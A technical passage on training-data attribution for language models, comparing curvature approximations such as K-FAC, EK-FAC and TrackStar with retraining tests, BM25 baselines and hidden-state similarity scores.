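The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Take a layer with a single weight and two training examples. If the first example has input a = 3 and derivative g = 1, and the second has a = 1 and g = 3, the true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 9. If the pairs are instead (3, 3) and (1, 1), it is 41. K-FAC gives 5 × 5 = 25 in both cases, because it averages a² and g² separately and so ignores which input went with which derivative.

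EK-FAC fixes part of this. It keeps K-FAC's directions, the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, but goes through the data once more to measure the average squared gradient along each one. For the single weight, this gives the correct values of 9 and 41. In a real layer, the steepest direction may be a combination that no product of an input direction and an output direction can match. EK-FAC can't recover that direction, because it corrects only the curvature along K-FAC's directions and not the directions themselves.

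### TrackStar

TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) developed in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines compression with curvature. It first divides each gradient by the optimiser's record of past gradient sizes. Then it compresses the gradient of each weight matrix with two small random matrices, as LoGra does. Finally it estimates the curvature directly in the compressed space, from the average M of ĝĝᵀ, where ĝ is a compressed gradient. The score is a cosine similarity:

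cos(M^(−1/2)ĝ, M^(−1/2)ĝ_test).

For the GPT-2 layer, M has 4,096 rows and columns and takes up 67 MB. The average includes gradients of both training and test examples, with weights chosen to suppress directions that dominate the test gradients and would otherwise dominate the score.

M approximates the curvature less closely than K-FAC's matrices do because it uses the labels in the dataset instead of labels drawn from the model. If the one-weight model had no penalty and predicted every label exactly, all the gradients would be zero, so M would be zero too, but the loss would still have a curvature of 2.

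Using the cosine also discards the gradients' lengths. This prevents a few badly fitted examples from filling every list, the problem that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found with film reviews. But the score no longer estimates how much the loss would change, so a text that would barely change the model can rank first if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the query's.

### Does better curvature give better scores?

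A more exact Hessian may not improve influence scores, because the influence formula assumes a minimum that deep networks rarely reach. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, on networks small enough for the full Hessian to be computed. They trained these networks on 1,617 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels, and for each setting they retrained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the data to measure the LDS.

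More accurate curvature approximations generally gave better scores. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton version did best, followed by Gauss–Newton without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much each approximation step contributed to the total decline from the full Hessian to K-FAC in a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units. The first number in each cell is the step's share of the added error in the inverse Hessian, and the second is its share of the fall in LDS.

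| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton replaces the Hessian | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Ignore links between layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Use K-FAC's directions (EK-FAC) | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| Use K-FAC's curvature along them | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the error in most settings, as Hong and colleagues conclude. They also blame these eigenvalues for most of the damage to the scores, but the eigenvalues accounted for at most 46% of the fall in LDS in each of the eight settings they report. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the links between layers did the most harm, although it added little error by their measure. EK-FAC, K-FAC and TrackStar all ignore those links, so approximating the curvature within each layer more accurately would not recover this loss.

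After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton version caused most of the fall, but this result needs some care too because the network is still far from a minimum. The networks also used tanh activations, which are curved everywhere. With ReLU, the Gauss–Newton Hessian equals the true one within each layer, so the first step would lose only links between layers, which the second step discards anyway. Hong and colleagues ignored directions with curvature below 0.0001 instead of using damping, whereas language-model studies use damping, which may hide some of these differences.

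Liu and colleagues checked scores against actual retraining on larger models. They trained GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B for 16 further steps on 512 short passages of encyclopedia text. They repeated each run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time and keeping everything else the same, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured changes. The compressed version of EK-FAC uses 64 × 64 numbers per weight matrix.

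| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| AdamW-influence, partial gradients | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Compression did no harm on the two smaller models but lowered EK-FAC's correlation by a quarter on the largest. 4,096 numbers were enough for a layer with 2 million weights but may be too few for one with tens of millions. The drop could also be due to chance, because the test used only one training run per model and 50 removals.

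The better scores in the last row come from following the optimiser through the run, which EK-FAC and TrackStar don't do. MAGIC reached 0.83 on GPT-2, the only model small enough for it. AdamW-influence can't use ordinary random projection, because AdamW rescales each parameter separately and projection mixes the parameters. Liu and colleagues instead kept 8,192 randomly chosen gradient entries per layer and averaged the scores over ten selections. The test favours methods that follow the optimiser, since it is about what would have happened in one particular run. It also doesn't include a plain gradient dot product for comparison, so it can't show how much EK-FAC's curvature contributes.

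### Looking for grammar and facts

Repeating a full pretraining run for each removed example is infeasible, so researchers usually test attribution to pretraining data by checking whether the top-ranked texts look relevant. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a filtering test that is stricter because it uses only cases in which removing the relevant sentences changed the model's answer. They ran it on GPT-2 models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

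Four of the properties are grammatical. For example, a model should prefer "There are few cars" to "There are all cars". For each pair, Sindlinger and colleagues scored up to five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the wrong one. For the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table shows the percentage of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the property. Gradient similarity is the cosine between compressed gradients from the final model, without using curvature.

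| Property | Test pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 354 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Negative polarity ("anymore") | 33 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| "There are" with a quantifier | 69 | 77 | 78 | 86 |
| Question word order ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37 | 15 | 50 |

K-FAC came first every time, which supports the case for modelling curvature. TrackStar was slightly ahead on facts, where the best scores were only 35% for a model trained on a general corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. This study's version of TrackStar omitted the step that divides by the optimiser's record, so the result may understate the original method's performance.

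EK-FAC's more carefully computed eigenvalues hardly helped. On a smaller sample of sentences, EK-FAC averaged 56.1% over the four properties and K-FAC 55.9% when both used the same procedure, and their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. The method of saving memory when scoring many test examples mattered more. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* had compressed the test gradients to low-rank matrices and processed them in batches, reporting little error. In a small check with 16 pairs per property, rankings from that procedure had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from random projection.

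The baseline was BM25, a formula from search engines that looks only at shared words. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) writes the score of a training text as the following sum over the words t of the test text:

Σ log((N + 1)/Nₜ) · (k₁ + 1)fₜ/(k₁(1 − b + bL/L̄) + fₜ).

Nₜ is the number of training texts, out of N, that contain the word, and fₜ is how often the word occurs in this text. L is the text's length, L̄ is the average length, and k₁ and b are settings. Rare words therefore count most, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long texts score lower.

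On reflexives, BM25 scored 100%, against 30% for K-FAC, because sentences with the property nearly always contain "himself" or a similar word. It roughly tied with K-FAC on question word order and did worse than the best influence method elsewhere. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same sentences for a model that had learned nothing from them. A high score on the reflexives test therefore doesn't show that a method has found the sentences the model learned from.

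Many of K-FAC's misses also contained related grammar, so not all of them are mistakes. A model can learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee", but counting only sentences with the exact property treats such sentences as errors. To find out whether they are, an experimenter would have to delete them and train the model again.

The scores for reflexives and negative polarity also depended on comparison with a matching wrong sentence; influence on the correct sentence alone was a much poorer guide. A developer asking why a model wrote something usually has no such sentence, so these percentages are probably optimistic for ordinary use. The comparison made little difference for the other two properties or for facts.

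Facts are also hard to trace because a model may not depend on the sentences that state them. The Wikipedia model answered correctly on 659 of the 3,221 facts for which the corpus had enough evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in one of those facts, and many that mentioned only one. The retrained model still answered correctly on 398 of the 659 facts. Some statements probably escaped the filter because they spelled the names differently, but many of the other correct answers may have come from indirect evidence or lucky guesses among the listed options.

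About 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts had no finite verb, such as a dateline with only "Buenos Aires" and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues blame these sentences' high ranking on the scaling of all gradients to the same length, since one mention of a name makes up most of the gradient of a very short text.

Earlier studies had similar trouble with facts. As Sindlinger and colleagues recount, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They found a supporting document in the top 500 for only 30% to 55% of factual questions. These results suggest that influence functions work poorly as a search tool. They are weaker evidence about how accurately influence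 functions estimate the effect of retraining, because the text that states a fact most clearly may not be the one whose removal matters most.

### Hidden states and other substitutes

Gradients take this much work and shared words sometimes do as well, so a signal that takes less computation might be enough. The simplest candidate is the similarity of the model's hidden states, its internal activations as it reads each text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported that influence functions often failed on language models in tests where hidden-state similarity succeeded. They compared the final layer's activations at the last token of each text, which gives the activation factor of a last-layer score, h · h′, without the errors.

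Dropping the errors removes the main cause of repetitive last-layer rankings, so the simpler score plausibly works better for retrieval. But it also removes the only part of the score that depends on whether the model could still learn from an example. Two similar texts get a high score even if the model already predicted one of them perfectly and training on it changed nothing. This problem doesn't show up in a test that rewards finding texts of the same kind.

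*Influcoder* (June 2026) and *Concept Influence* (February 2026) propose other substitutes that need less compute. *Concept Influence*, by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, measures influence on a concept inside the model instead of on the loss. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kowal and colleagues found that ordinary influence scores pick out examples related to generic content in the test text, while the concept-based version finds examples of the trait in question more directly.

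In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth examined whether one kind of score can substitute for another. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared 12 scores on 1,000 documents. The scores came from gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, or shared words.

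Scores from different sources agreed poorly, and the rank correlation between gradient scores and text-embedding similarity was negligible. The nearest neighbours of selected documents may explain why. On mathematics and coding exercises, word matching often matched repeated prompt templates. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, which are a similar type of behaviour on different topics.

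Even gradient-based methods agree less than they appear to. Schoenegger and Roth also measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing is right half the time. Plain gradients predicted a curvature-based score's pairwise rankings well, although the two methods had almost no rank correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on individual comparisons but not on the whole ranking. A simpler possible explanation is that their test fits a separate regression for each test document, and the regression can reverse the order, so an exactly backwards ranking counts as perfectly predictable. High predictability with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two rankings match for some test documents and are reversed for others, which would swap proponents and opponents.

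The curvature in that comparison came from DataInf's formula, so the result may not carry over to EK-FAC. The study also did not retrain any models, so it can't show which scores are right. Schoenegger and Roth recommend that developers who use a fast method to shortlist documents for a slower one choose both methods from the same family. A shortlist based on shared words or hidden states could drop the documents that a gradient method would have ranked first.
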